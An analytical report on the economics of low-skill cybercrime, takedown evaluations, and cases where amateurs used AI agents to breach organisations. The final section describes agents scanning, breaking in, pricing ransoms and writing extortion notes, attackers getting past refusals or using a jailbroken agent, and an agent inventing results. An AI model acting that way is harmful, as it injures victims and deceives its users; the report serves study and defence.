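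Most customers in the cash-out category bought raw material or advice, rather than a service that turned stolen data into money for them. The three best-selling groups of listings, with 63 percent of the category's revenue, were computer-generated card numbers that no bank had issued, full details of stolen cards, and guides to making money or recruiting people to move it. The category's large size is therefore compatible with Herley and Florêncio's view that turning stolen data into money was the hard part, since most buyers still had to do that themselves.

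The researchers found no offers of customer service, which a ransomware group needs to deal with its victims, or of code that alters a bank's website on the victim's screen.

Most sellers didn't get rich either. Just under 10 percent of them took 80 percent of the revenue, an average of about $40,000 each over the whole period. The rest averaged less than $1,000.

Sales did grow, so open markets can work when buyers have some protection. TU Delft's *Cybercriminals don't simply buy their technology off the shelf* mentions the comparison to a "cybercrime IKEA", but sales grew much more slowly than such warnings would suggest. Van Wegberg and colleagues point out that ransomware made more than $1 billion in 2016, according to the FBI, while sales of all business components on these markets came to about $2 million that year. If newcomers could have assembled a ransomware business from these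 components, that much money should have caused a rush to buy them.

The study leaves out a lot of trade, because booters, phishing subscriptions and affiliate programmes mostly use their own websites. It also probably undercounts sales. The researchers' estimate for all trade on AlphaBay, the largest market, is about half the figure in an American court complaint, though they suspect the complaint counted some payments twice. Even twice the estimated component sales would be tiny compared with ransomware's income. The protections against cheating helped people trade, but they did not bring the hardest parts of the business onto the market.

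### The dull work behind a service

A buyer who wants to grow can start his own service, as some booter customers did. For *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), Collier, Clayton and colleagues drew on 11 interviews with people who ran booters, and on forum and chat posts about similar work. They found that most of it was ordinary office work. Operators rented servers, moved when a hosting company banned them, replaced blocked payment accounts and helped customers who didn't understand the website. Forum moderators read huge numbers of posts, often for about $20 a month or nothing.

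Customers noticed this work only when it went wrong. One booter operator apologised to his users for "more downtime than uptime" and promised new servers within two days. Customers quickly leave an unreliable booter, so the few services that run smoothly tend to grow. Newcomers often resell capacity from these services instead of competing with them. Resellers avoid some of the work but depend on their suppliers. One operator said 70 percent of his attack capacity came from other sites.

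The work also brought little respect from other hackers. Some workers liked it at first because they could earn money while playing video games, but many lost interest. "I had a Mirai botnet but got bored n deleted it", one person wrote in a chat channel. A former booter operator lost all motivation after almost a year. Collier and colleagues compare these workers to low-level drug dealers, who put up with poor pay because they hope to become major players.

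Boredom doesn't always end a criminal career. Marcus Hutchins gave up his botnets and hosting business partly because of "whiny customers", then turned to writing malware, which he enjoyed more. Collier and colleagues consider him an exception, because few people in this line of work have the skill to move on to harder work. The interviews cover only booters, and people who agree to be interviewed may be more disillusioned than those who don't.

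Fear of arrest seems to have held back fewer people. Booter customers generally believe that their offences are too petty to interest the police, and they are right. Operators often wrongly believe that the customer carries all the legal responsibility. *Risky Business?* (van de Laarschot and van Wegberg, 2021), a study of sellers on an anonymous market, suggests that sellers of digital goods may see less risk than sellers of physical ones. Someone who starts a service runs a greater risk because he loses the protection of being a minor customer, perhaps without realising it.

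### Spam in six stages

In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) treat online crimes as start-up businesses and ask six questions about each: what made it possible, what keeps newcomers out, how it can grow, what slows its growth, why defenders fail to stop it, and what finally limits it. The table gives the answers for spam, based mostly on the evidence from Storm and Cutwail.

| Stage | Spam |
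|---|---|
| Preconditions | Email cost almost nothing to send, and online shops paid commissions |
| Barriers to entry | After mail providers began blocking known senders, a spammer needed a botnet |
| Pathways to scale | Botnet owners rented out their machines, and affiliate programmes ran the shops |
| Bottlenecks | Most new machines were on a blacklist within hours, good address lists were scarce, and shops needed a bank to process card payments |
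| Weak defenders | The costs were spread over countless mail providers and users, and Cutwail recovered after its hosting company closed |
| Saturation | Many spammers wrote to the same people and had to get past the same filters |

Renting a botnet let a newcomer enter the business, but it did not give him good addresses or make recipients more likely to buy. Herley and Florêncio note that an address list yields less if other phishers have used it in the same week. A list that comes free with the software is therefore worth little, because every other customer has it too.

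Newcomers were also short of money. A criminal group can't raise venture capital, so it has to fund growth from its profits. The Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper compares this to running a technology company with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A newcomer who could afford only small orders from Cutwail, and who got results like Storm's, would have lost money on every order and never saved enough for the much cheaper bulk rate.

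### Small incomes, considerable harm

These obstacles explain why people earned little, but they don't show that those people did little harm. Herley and Florêncio warn against measuring harm by criminals' income. They compare a phisher who gets 100 passwords from every million emails with one who gets only one. The second steals a hundredth as much, but mail providers have to filter just as many messages, and the emails damage people's trust in their bank about as much. Unsuccessful phishers far outnumber successful ones, so Herley and Florêncio think the unsuccessful ones probably cause most of this indirect harm, though they don't measure each group's share.

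Unsuccessful offenders may also be harder to deter, because someone who hopes to get rich may keep going after repeated losses that would make a business stop. Herley and Florêncio therefore want security companies to stop publishing exaggerated estimates of criminal profits, which they believe attract newcomers.

Harassment and vandalism don't have to make money. Someone who takes a rival offline or publishes a fake nude of a classmate has what he wanted, so he doesn't need a way to collect payment, a trustworthy partner or paying customers. Hughes and colleagues cite the Grok images as an example of harm that a public product made possible "out of the box", without skilled adaptation. The economic obstacles that kept many thieves poor did not prevent this kind of abuse.

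### Which obstacles can better tools remove?

Much of the dull work is a technical problem. Collier and colleagues found that operators had mostly not automated it because they lacked the skill, so a tool that could maintain servers and answer customers would remove a real limit. Hughes and colleagues describe the difficulty of automating administration, customer management and cashing out as a key barrier to growth, and expect logistics to be a promising use for AI. But some of this work exists only because hosting companies and payment services keep closing criminals' accounts. Better software could help an operator recover faster, but wouldn't stop those companies from closing the next account.

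Finding honest partners is a social problem. Reviews and escrow help with simple purchases, but a newcomer still has to persuade an established group that he is worth a share of its profits. Better tools may make this harder, because a group has no reason to take on a new partner for a skill that anyone can buy, and because the tools also make it easier to fake convincing evidence of past success.

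Turning stolen data into money is partly a technical problem, but it also depends on banks, which can block a payment no matter how good the phishing page was. Lack of capital and saturation are economic problems. Cheaper tools can ease the lack of capital, but they can also make saturation worse. A spammer gains an advantage if only he can send twice as many messages for the same money, but if all spammers can, they compete for the same recipients and each message is likely to earn less.

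## Which measures reduced abuse by amateurs?

The best evidence comes from booters, because police and companies have acted against them repeatedly since 2015 and several organisations count denial-of-service attacks weekly. Announcements of seized servers are just as common for spam, phishing and malware, but few researchers have measured what happened afterwards.

### Looking for dips in the weekly count

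Attack numbers rise and fall for many reasons, so a fall after a police raid proves little by itself. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier and colleagues therefore estimated how many attacks their decoy servers would have recorded each week if nothing unusual had happened. Their model covers June 2016 to April 2019 and has this form:

log(expected attacks in a week) = constant + trend + month + Easter + intervention

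The month terms account for seasonal changes. The intervention term is zero except in the weeks after a particular event. For the FBI's action of December 2018 it is −0.393, so attacks were 32 percent below the expected number (e^(−0.393) = 0.675). Criminologists use such models when an event affects everyone at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

The researchers looked for periods in which attacks fell well below the model's predictions, rather than testing a fixed list of police actions. They found five periods and matched them to events that had been in the news or widely noticed among booter users. About a dozen such events took place in those three years, so some matches could be coincidences, and the model's very small error probabilities don't account for this.

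The table lists the five events. Its last column is the size of the fall in attacks multiplied by its duration, a rough measure of how many weeks' worth of attacks each event may have prevented.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| British court sentences a man who had helped vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
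| Police close Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| American court sentences one of Mirai's creators, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI closes several booters, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

Many booters advertised on HackForums, and customers compared them there. The forum's owner closed the section and banned booter adverts after a phone call with an FBI agent. This removed the easiest way for customers to find a booter, although no booter lost its servers. A replacement forum opened a few months later and attracted only about 800 members.

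Other events may have contributed to this fall. The police had arrested the operators of vDOS seven weeks earlier, and in December 2016, while attacks were still low, police in 13 countries arrested 34 booter users and questioned and cautioned 101. Oddly, attacks on France fell by 52 percent, more than in any other country the researchers examined, even though they suggest that other events affected French customers less because those customers had French-language booters of their own.

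The 40 percent fall after the Mirai sentencing is even harder to interpret. The sentence was community service, a large restitution payment and six months of home confinement, which is not obviously more frightening than the earlier arrests. Collier and colleagues note that other events were also disrupting the market. The fall lasted only two weeks in Britain and Poland, and it was not statistically significant in France and Russia. The 2017 sentencing of Titaniumstresser's operator to 24 months did not coincide with a significant fall. Collier and colleagues conclude that publicity about court cases has no consistent effect.

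### Reprisals and crowded competitors

Webstresser was the largest booter when police closed it. Attacks worldwide began to fall only after two weeks, and the market was back to normal within a few more weeks. Meanwhile, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 percent for four weeks, presumably because customers or operators were taking revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation. The closure also took several smaller booters offline, probably because they had been reselling Webstresser's capacity.

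In December 2018, the FBI announced three arrests and seized 15 web addresses, which took seven booters offline, including two of the three largest. Many customers moved to the remaining large one, whose market share reached about 60 percent. The movement of offenders to another service, method or target after an intervention is called displacement. Displacement was incomplete in this case because some of the smaller booters could not handle the extra customers and stopped working properly. Growth resumed in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

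The booters' own running totals fell at the same time as the decoy records, so a fault in the decoys is an unlikely explanation. But *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019), which examined traffic at a large internet exchange and two internet providers for about 40 days before and after the seizure, found no significant fall in the traffic that reached victims or in the number of systems under attack. Traffic to the badly configured computers that booters use to produce their floods did fall. For one type of these computers, it dropped by about three-quarters at the exchange.

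The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kopp and colleagues counted only large attacks by one method, to avoid counting harmless traffic, while most of the fall in the decoy records was in attacks by another method. The traffic to the badly configured computers also included scans by people looking for such computers, so it could fall without attacks falling as much. Collier and colleagues add that Kopp and colleagues studied too short a period to allow for seasonal changes. Even so, a fall of a third in all attacks should have been visible in most kinds of data, so the decoy records may overstate the relief for victims, especially those facing larger attacks.

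Kopp and colleagues also found that one of the seized booters had a spare web address ready. Within three days the site at that address was among the million most popular on the internet, and customers' old passwords still worked.

### Warning people who search for a booter

After HackForums banned their adverts, some booters looked for customers elsewhere, and at least one bought adverts on Google. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) then bought Google adverts too. From late December 2017 to June 2018, its adverts warned young people in Britain who searched for terms related to booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues.

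Collier and colleagues compared attacks on Britain with attacks on the United States, where the adverts did not appear. They scaled each country's attack count to equal 100 in June 2016 and calculated the slope of each trend.

| | Slope in 2017 | Slope during the adverts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.2 | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| United States | 5.3 | 6.8 | +1.5 |

Attacks on Britain stopped growing, while attacks on the United States grew faster than before. The number in Britain stayed flat until August, about two months after the campaign, and then began to rise again.

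If attacks on Britain would otherwise have grown by 1 percent a week, as the worldwide total did, six months without growth would have left them roughly 23 percent below the expected level at the end and 12 percent below it on average. That would be a reduction of about three weeks' worth of attacks, nearly as much as the FBI action achieved, though only for British victims. Attacks on Britain had been growing more slowly than attacks on America, so the true reduction was probably smaller.

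The comparison involves only one country with adverts and one without, so anything else that affected Britain alone in those months could have produced the same pattern. The vDOS sentencing took place in Britain just before the adverts began, but it is a weak explanation because a short drop at the start of the period would have made the trend afterwards look steeper, not flatter. The method also assumes that people in Britain mostly attack others in Britain. This is plausible for quarrels over games, but the decoys can't confirm it because they record only the victim's location.

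*The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) provides a better test, using seven later police campaigns from 2021 and 2022. It compares the change in attacks where a campaign ran with the change where it did not (a difference-in-differences design). The campaigns ran in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Portugal, according to ONE Conference's *The effect of online ad campaigns on cybercrime*. Vu and colleagues summarise the results as mixed short-term effects, so police do not seem able to repeat the British success reliably.

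If the British adverts did work, they also help answer the earlier question of which customers caused the growth in attacks. A warning next to search results mainly reaches people who are still looking for a booter, since regular customers already have an account. Collier and colleagues therefore infer that growth in Britain came from new customers, not from existing ones attacking more often. The evidence is indirect, but it fits the idea that booters kept bringing in amateurs.

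### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

The best-documented operation began on December 14, 2022, when American authorities seized the web addresses of 48 booters. In May 2023 they seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. Researchers worked with the police beforehand, testing booters and ranking them by size, and hosted the page that visitors to the seized sites saw. Vu and colleagues could therefore track the sites, their visitors and the number of attacks.

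Twenty-five of the 48 booters in the first wave came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most used nearly the same name with a different ending, and some gave customers extra days to make up for the interruption. All 11 booters in the second wave came back, in a median of 42 hours. The median time from registering a new address to having a working site fell from eight hours in the first wave to two in the second. The share of seized addresses registered with American companies fell from 88 to 69 percent, so the next seizure would need more help from abroad.

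The sites that returned regained only a small part of their traffic. The seized addresses had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, while their replacements together received about 5,000. Vu and colleagues estimated the loss at 80 to 90 percent. After the second wave, visits to the replacements fell by another 70 percent but recovered within two weeks. By then, the remaining customers were probably the more determined ones.

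Attacks fell much less than visits. The table shows all four records the researchers used. The percentages come from their model, which is similar to the one for 2018. The last column shows the change around Christmas a year earlier, when there was no takedown.

| Record | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | Modelled change, first wave | Modelled change, Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
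| Cambridge decoys | 45,000 → 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| Second decoy network | 80,000 → 40,000 | −43% | +24%, not significant |
| NETSCOUT, reflected attacks only | 100,000 → 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million → 45 million | −13% | −9%, not significant |

Vu and colleagues put the fall at 20 to 40 percent and its duration at six weeks at most. They found no significant fall in attacks sent directly to the victim, which booters sell less often. The second wave had no significant effect in any of the four records.

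Even the effect of the first wave is uncertain. In two records, attacks had fallen by about as much at Christmas 2021 without any police action. The other two showed no significant fall that year, but all four showed one in 2022, so the takedown probably contributed something. The researchers treat the measured fall as an upper limit on the takedown's effect because it may include an ordinary seasonal decline.

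Attacks recovered even though the seized sites did not, partly because the two largest booters, which claimed more than half of all attacks, stayed open through both waves. New small booters also opened, and some customers probably moved to them. Resellers' automated orders also help explain the difference, since they don't count as visits. Some resellers' programs kept sending orders to seized booters for months, apparently because nobody had noticed that the orders no longer produced attacks.

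The police also tried to make customers distrust the market. Before the first wave, the NCA set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. These sites received 7,001 visits in about two months, peaking at 1,234 on December 30, but interest faded within about a week. The NCA also posted on HackForums, and Dutch police visited the booters' chat channels. Messages in the seized booters' channels fell from about 1,000 to 300 a week over two months.

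No one has been able to separate the effect of the fake sites from that of the seizures. But Vu and colleagues found that forum users' attitudes had changed since 2018. Fewer claimed that booters were legal or that the police didn't care, and more worried about arrest. Twenty-three of the 48 operators never reopened, and one departing operator wrote that the income was risky and could not last. These changes are hard to measure, but they could matter after the number of attacks has recovered.

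The first wave of takedowns reduced attacks for only six weeks, which is short for such a large operation. If every takedown worked as well, police would need eight or nine a year to keep attacks down permanently. More frequent takedowns might not work as well, since the second wave came less than five months after the first and had almost no effect. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* argues that short disruptions are still useful when they come before Christmas or school holidays.

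### Police action since then

Operations have become more frequent since 2023, but nobody has published a comparable evaluation of them. German police closed a booter in April 2024, and in November they closed a website that reviewed such services. The next month, an international operation closed 27 booters and identified 300 users. The NCA also asked Google to remove booters from its search results, and Vu and colleagues report that booters have almost disappeared from those results. Like the HackForums closure, this makes booters harder to find, so its effect would be worth measuring.

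In several of these cases, authorities had already acted against the same people or services. Polish police arrested four booter administrators in 2025, some of whom had run websites seized in earlier operations, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*. Greig reports that NightmareStresser had lost another web address in 2022. It then had nearly four more years to collect customers.

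The operation of April 2026 combined most of the methods that police had tried before. The Brussels Times reports that police arrested four people, took down 53 web addresses and sent users more than 75,000 warnings. American and Dutch authorities also bought search adverts to reach people around the world. Police had never sent warnings by email and letter on this scale, but because they used all these measures at the same time, it will be difficult to tell which one worked. The U.S. Justice Department, which had by then seized more than 100 web addresses, acknowledged in its announcement that booters had "continued to proliferate" in recent years.

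Attack counts from 2026 do not show whether the April police operation reduced attacks. *'Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control'* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the security company Link11 counted 42 percent fewer attacks on European organisations in the first half of the year, and partly credits the police. But the operation came more than halfway through that period, and the attacks that did take place reached record sizes. Cloudflare's worldwide count for the same six months was higher than its average for half of 2025.

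Malware services show a similar pattern of seizure and return. In June 2026, police acted against three services, including StealC, a password-stealing program rented to criminals. *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes seized servers and frozen money. Police acted against StealC again in November, and *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports another large set of stolen passwords. Either the first operation missed part of the service or its operators rebuilt it in less than five months.

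### Cutting off payments and hosting

Offenders can cheaply replace a seized web address, so some defenders have instead looked for a chokepoint, a resource that many offenders depend on and few firms supply.

PayPal closed booters' accounts, and many operators switched to Bitcoin, but most customers did not follow. Collier and colleagues cite a study of vDOS's leaked records in which only 11 percent of the customers who had paid by PayPal later paid in Bitcoin. People who wanted to buy attacks from Lizard Stresser also complained that they had no bitcoins. Paying in cryptocurrency was enough trouble to put off someone who wanted to win a game, though it was not difficult for an expert.

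Some of the other 89 percent may have found a booter that still took PayPal, and others may have let their subscriptions end even without the ban. Nobody has shown that the total number of attacks fell, and vDOS probably remained profitable until the police arrested its operators. Most booters now take cryptocurrency, so another PayPal ban would affect fewer of their customers.

For spam, the best-known hosting shutdown was that of McColo, an American company that hosted the control servers of several large botnets. On November 11, 2008, the two firms that connected McColo to the internet cut it off. Google's mail-filtering service Postini measured a fall in spam of about 70 percent. The fall was so large and sudden that its cause is unusually clear. But operators could move their control servers to another host. The Cutwail botnet soon recovered, and by the second half of March 2009 spam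 was back to its earlier level.

McColo's customers were botnet operators. The shutdown affected amateurs indirectly, because those who rented a botnet could not send anything while it was down. Closing one company could therefore stop many renters at once without anyone having to identify them.

The banks behind spam shops were a narrower chokepoint. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) bought more than 100 products advertised in spam and traced the card payments. Three banks handled the payments for about 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Shops had many more web hosts and address registrars to choose from and could replace either quickly. Replacing a bank was harder, because the new bank had to be willing to accept a business likely to get it into trouble with the card networks.

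*Click Trajectories* identified the banks as the weak point but did not test what would happen if they withdrew. In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues studied attempts to make them withdraw. Companies whose products the shops copied made test purchases, identified the bank and complained to the card network. Shops lost their accounts, and some sales programmes closed or could no longer take cards reliably. The spammers who advertised for these programmes lost their commissions, even if no one had interfered with their botnets or email lists.

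Pressure through banks and card networks works only where the offender needs customers to pay through an ordinary bank. Phishers steal card numbers instead, and ransomware groups ask for cryptocurrency. It also depends on someone having a reason to complain. Companies that sold the original medicines and software had one, but a teenager who loses a game because of a booter has no similar company to complain to a card network on their behalf.

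### How the measures compare

The table ranks the measures roughly by how much abuse they prevented and how long the effect lasted, adjusted somewhat for the quality of the evidence. The measures in the middle are close, and better data could easily change their order.

| Measure | Size | Duration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting McColo | About 70% less spam | About four months | Clear cause, but a single case |
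| Closing HackForums' booter section | 30% fewer attacks | 13 weeks | Moderate, because other police action overlapped |
| Closing several large booters in 2018 | 32% fewer attacks | 10 weeks | Moderate, because network data showed no relief for victims |
| British search adverts | Growth stopped | Six to eight months | Weak to moderate, with mixed results elsewhere |
| First wave of seizures, 2022 | 20–40% fewer attacks | Up to six weeks | Four records agree, but Christmas may explain part of it |
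| Closing one large booter, Webstresser | 21% fewer attacks | Three weeks | Moderate, with reprisals in one country |
| Sentencing offenders | From no visible effect to 40% fewer attacks | Up to eight weeks | Weak and inconsistent |
| Second wave of seizures, 2023 | No significant fall | – | Four records agree |

The table omits payment measures because studies measured their effects on customers and income, not on abuse. Judged only by lost customers, the PayPal ban would rank near the top. Cutting spam shops off from their banks may have had a more lasting effect than anything in the table, but *Priceless* measured the trouble this caused sellers rather than the amount of spam, which was also falling for other reasons in those years.

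The more effective measures made a service harder to find or disrupted many sellers at once. Closing one booter sent its customers to others, and arresting one person had even less effect. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, also interviewed police officers and booter operators and reached a similar conclusion. Their attack records were of the same kind and covered the same five years as those in the earlier study, so their paper does more to explain the earlier findings than to confirm them.

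Arrests may still be necessary to stop operators from opening new sites after a seizure. About half of the booters seized in December 2022 came back. No one has compared takedowns that included arrests with similar ones that did not.

### Why casual users are easier to deter

Many booter customers believed they were doing nothing seriously wrong, and a short advert can correct that belief while someone is looking for a booter. Collier and colleagues doubt that customers were carefully weighing the risk of punishment. They think the warnings worked by contradicting booter users' claims to one another that attacks were harmless and practically legal. Professional criminals already know that their business is illegal, so they learn nothing from the advert.

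Casual customers also know few alternatives. Of the internet addresses used to visit the seized sites, 75 percent connected to only one of them. An address is not the same as a person, and some visitors may have known booters that were still open, but many customers had evidently never needed a second supplier. When theirs disappeared, they had to search again, with fewer booters left to find, while the few who knew many booters could switch immediately.

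Amateurs also have less to lose by stopping. Someone who lives off fraud will learn to use a new payment method or pay more for a better host, but a player who wants to knock a rival offline may stop being angry before he gets past the same obstacle. Few booter customers hide their internet addresses or use false identities, so police can identify them and send them warnings.

By contrast, research cited by Collier and colleagues found that sales on anonymous drug markets rose after a well-publicised sentence, and that a large police operation reduced the number of dealers for only about two months. Buyers there had already made the effort to learn to use anonymity software and cryptocurrency, so they were presumably more willing to make a little more effort.

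The same features make the effect short-lived. A warning deters only people who see it, and a new group of teenagers starts looking for booters every year. British attacks grew again within months of the last advert. Measures aimed at casual users therefore have to be repeated, although the British campaign suggests that this can be inexpensive. They also do not stop the most committed customers and operators. Vu and colleagues would still count it as a success if denial-of-service attacks became a problem of skilled individuals again, because there are far fewer such people.

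## What have people with little skill done with AI agents?

A booter can only flood its target with traffic, and a phishing kit can only collect what victims type in. An AI agent can attempt almost anything its user describes, including breaking into a company's network, a step that ransomware groups leave to their affiliates. Since August 2025, security researchers and AI companies have published detailed accounts of people who carried out real break-ins by giving an agent instructions in ordinary language. Some probably could not have done the work themselves, while others may have used the agent only to save time.

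### An extortionist and a ransomware seller

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes two early cases. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found the first by searching its users' activity for signs of crime. A criminal had used Claude Code, an agent that writes programs and runs commands on a computer, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The criminal may have hit at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

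Claude Code scanned thousands of possible entry points, helped break into networks, sorted the stolen files, and used the victims' own financial records to suggest how much to demand. It also wrote the ransom notes, with demands of between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic banned the accounts but doesn't say how much the victims paid.

The extortionist also contributed a good deal, giving Claude Code an instruction file that set out detailed methods of attack and which victims to attack first. The file looks more like the work of someone who had done this before, though a beginner could have copied it from someone else. Anthropic writes that such attacks would have been harder and slower for one person to carry out by hand, not that they would have been impossible. Claude Code probably helped mostly by letting the extortionist work faster and attack more victims, so the extortionist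 was probably not an amateur.

The second case is a better example of an amateur, although this person sold tools instead of attacking anyone. From at least January 2025, someone in Britain advertised ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have written the encryption or fixed faults in the program without Claude. In the older markets, an expert usually wrote the kit and amateurs bought it. In this case, perhaps neither the seller nor the buyers understood the product. Any buyers would still have had to get into a victim's network on their own, and Anthropic reports no sales or victims.

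Anthropic inferred the seller's lack of skill from the seller's requests to Claude. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because people also ask for help with things they could do slowly themselves. The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well and still left much of the programming to Claude.

The inference is stronger for a group of North Koreans who held programming jobs at Western companies under false identities. They needed Claude for routine code fixes and everyday work emails, and about 80 percent of their use was consistent with holding a job. North Korea used to train such workers for years. However, they belonged to a state programme, so their case is weak evidence of what a lone amateur could do.

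### A thousand sessions on someone else's server

The most detailed view of an amateur at work comes from *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026 by OALABS, a security research group. The attacker had put his AI agents on a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed, copied the attacker's entire working folder, and gave it to OALABS. The folder contained more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, a similar agent from OpenAI, including the attacker's orders and the agents' notes on their own reasoning.

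Many of the attacker's orders to Claude were vague. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* gives the example "recon this", which told Claude to find out what it could about a target. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote the attack code, checked that it had got in and collected the data. The folder documented break-ins at 14 or more companies.

The attacker stole his main tool, a copy of Claude Code, from a software developer whose server he had broken into in February 2026, and for a time both of them used it. Archived copies of other people's installations suggest that he stole agents regularly. An amateur who can't afford a tool, or doesn't want his name on the account, may therefore be able to use someone else's.

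After each successful break-in, Claude wrote a report that included an estimate of what the data might be worth. One list, titled "Goldmine", ranked the victims by possible ransom. Across the sessions, Claude refused nine times and Codex once, mostly when the attacker asked how to make money from stolen data. He got past most of these refusals and eventually received a list of suggestions, including extortion and selling the data. The logs contain no sign that he earned anything. The agent had helped with the technical work, but to make money he still had to find a buyer or frighten a victim into paying.

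He also identified himself by asking Claude to improve his résumé, which contained his full name, location and education. He later confirmed his home internet address while investigating a problem with one of his machines. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia.

He was very probably an amateur. OALABS had the whole record of his work and concluded that the agent supplied most of the structure and technical execution that he seemed to lack. His two-word orders alone would be weak evidence, since an expert in a hurry might type the same thing, and people can be good at breaking into computers but bad at hiding. The models he used were at least one generation old by then, so he did not need the best agents available.

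### Fewer than a hundred characters of instructions

In October 2026, Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched the internet for servers running Cairn, free software that coordinates several AI agents working on one problem. Some users had left their servers open to anyone. Fagerland found about two dozen that people were using for malicious purposes, and could watch the agents work. Reuters checked the most active user's records and identified victims. Its story appears in Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026).

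This user wrote in Chinese and attacked online shops and company websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The instructions outlined some preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters, or perhaps 60 words of English. In about three weeks, the agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into more than 100, or around 8 percent. Fagerland estimated that the AI models cost roughly $5,000, or about $50 per break-in.

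A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours. A hundred such break-ins would take 2,300 hours, more than a year's work for one person at 40 hours a week, not counting the time spent on the 1,100 sites where the agents failed. A human expert might have worked faster on each site or given up sooner, but very few people could have attacked this many sites one by one.

The harm is much less clear than the number of break-ins. The tractor maker Deere found no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the site involved held only product support information, and the engine maker Cummins was still investigating a site run by a supplier. Two smaller companies also confirmed they had been compromised. The other victims did not reply to Reuters, which could not establish how much data the agents had taken.

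Fagerland was impressed by the agents' technique. In one case they found no flaws in a large company's main application, searched for other systems connected to it, and got into one of them after hours of trial and error. "It's not script kiddie stuff," he said. He was describing the agents' work, but nobody knows how skilled their user was. The user could name preferred tactics, and so knew at least a little about breaking into websites. A professional who trusted the software might have written instructions just as short. The case is good evidence that an agent can do expert work with very little guidance, but it doesn't show that an amateur succeeded.

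Some others whom Fagerland watched had more obviously criminal aims. One stole a large amount of credit card data, and another told agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

### BabidiGhost's 1,801 orders

In November 2026, the security company SOCRadar reported on a French speaker calling himself BabidiGhost who attacked banks, insurers and town halls, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. He used an AI agent with its safeguards largely disabled. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn't* (2026) summarises SOCRadar's first report, which drew on a server that BabidiGhost had hijacked and left open to the internet. He had typed 1,801 instructions in nine days but could not find the files the agent had produced for him.

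*A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026) describes a hacker who gave his agent orders in misspelled French. In one, he asked whether the agent had any cryptocurrency keys in memory, "Or whatever." Another, in translation, was "Make me 13 files of 1,000 full records with IBAN, nice and tidy." (An IBAN is an international bank account number.)

BabidiGhost typed about 200 instructions a day, and his agent sent its model only about three requests for each one. He steered the agent almost constantly without understanding much of what it was doing, while the hacker whom Fagerland watched wrote a few sentences and let the agents work for hours.

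A week later, SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) substantially revised the earlier account, using data from a second server, where the agent itself had run. The table compares the two reports, with further details from ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* (2026). Metabase is a program that companies use to look at their own databases.

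| | First report, November 20 | Second report, November 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Nine days in November | October 16 to November 25 |
| Targets | More than 50 organisations and data sets | 19,979 Metabase servers, and other systems |
| Results | Of 14 targets studied closely, 2 breached, 3 partly breached, 4 resisted and 5 only scouted | 1,093 Metabase servers taken over |
| Operator's skill | Low | Low to moderate |
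| End of activity | Model provider cut off access on November 14 | Operator still giving orders on November 25 |

During the nine days covered by the first report, the agent stole an insurer's customer database and about 8.6 gigabytes of files from some 13 Belgian municipalities. According to the second report, the agent also took control of videoconferencing equipment at a United Nations office in Kenya and completely took over a French local government body's central system for user accounts. The recorded bill for the AI model was about $27.

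SOCRadar found that every successful break-in relied on an old problem, such as outdated software or a weak password. The script kiddies of 2000 worked in much the same way. The agent took over about 5.5 percent of the Metabase servers it tried, more than a thousand in total. It failed against organisations that required a second proof of identity at login or accepted connections only from approved addresses. One cryptocurrency exchange withstood more than 180 of the agent's attack programs.

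The fraud that SOCRadar could confirm was modest by comparison. BabidiGhost used stolen personal data to send fake €52 tax fines, 7,647 of which reached people in Belgium. He captured the details of at least seven payment cards. He also planned to sell data, which may have brought in more money.

The agent invented results at least once, so SOCRadar counted only damage for which it had other evidence. An expert can test whether an agent has broken into a server, but someone who can't find his own files may believe whatever the agent reports. Buyers of stolen cards similarly couldn't tell honest sellers from cheats.

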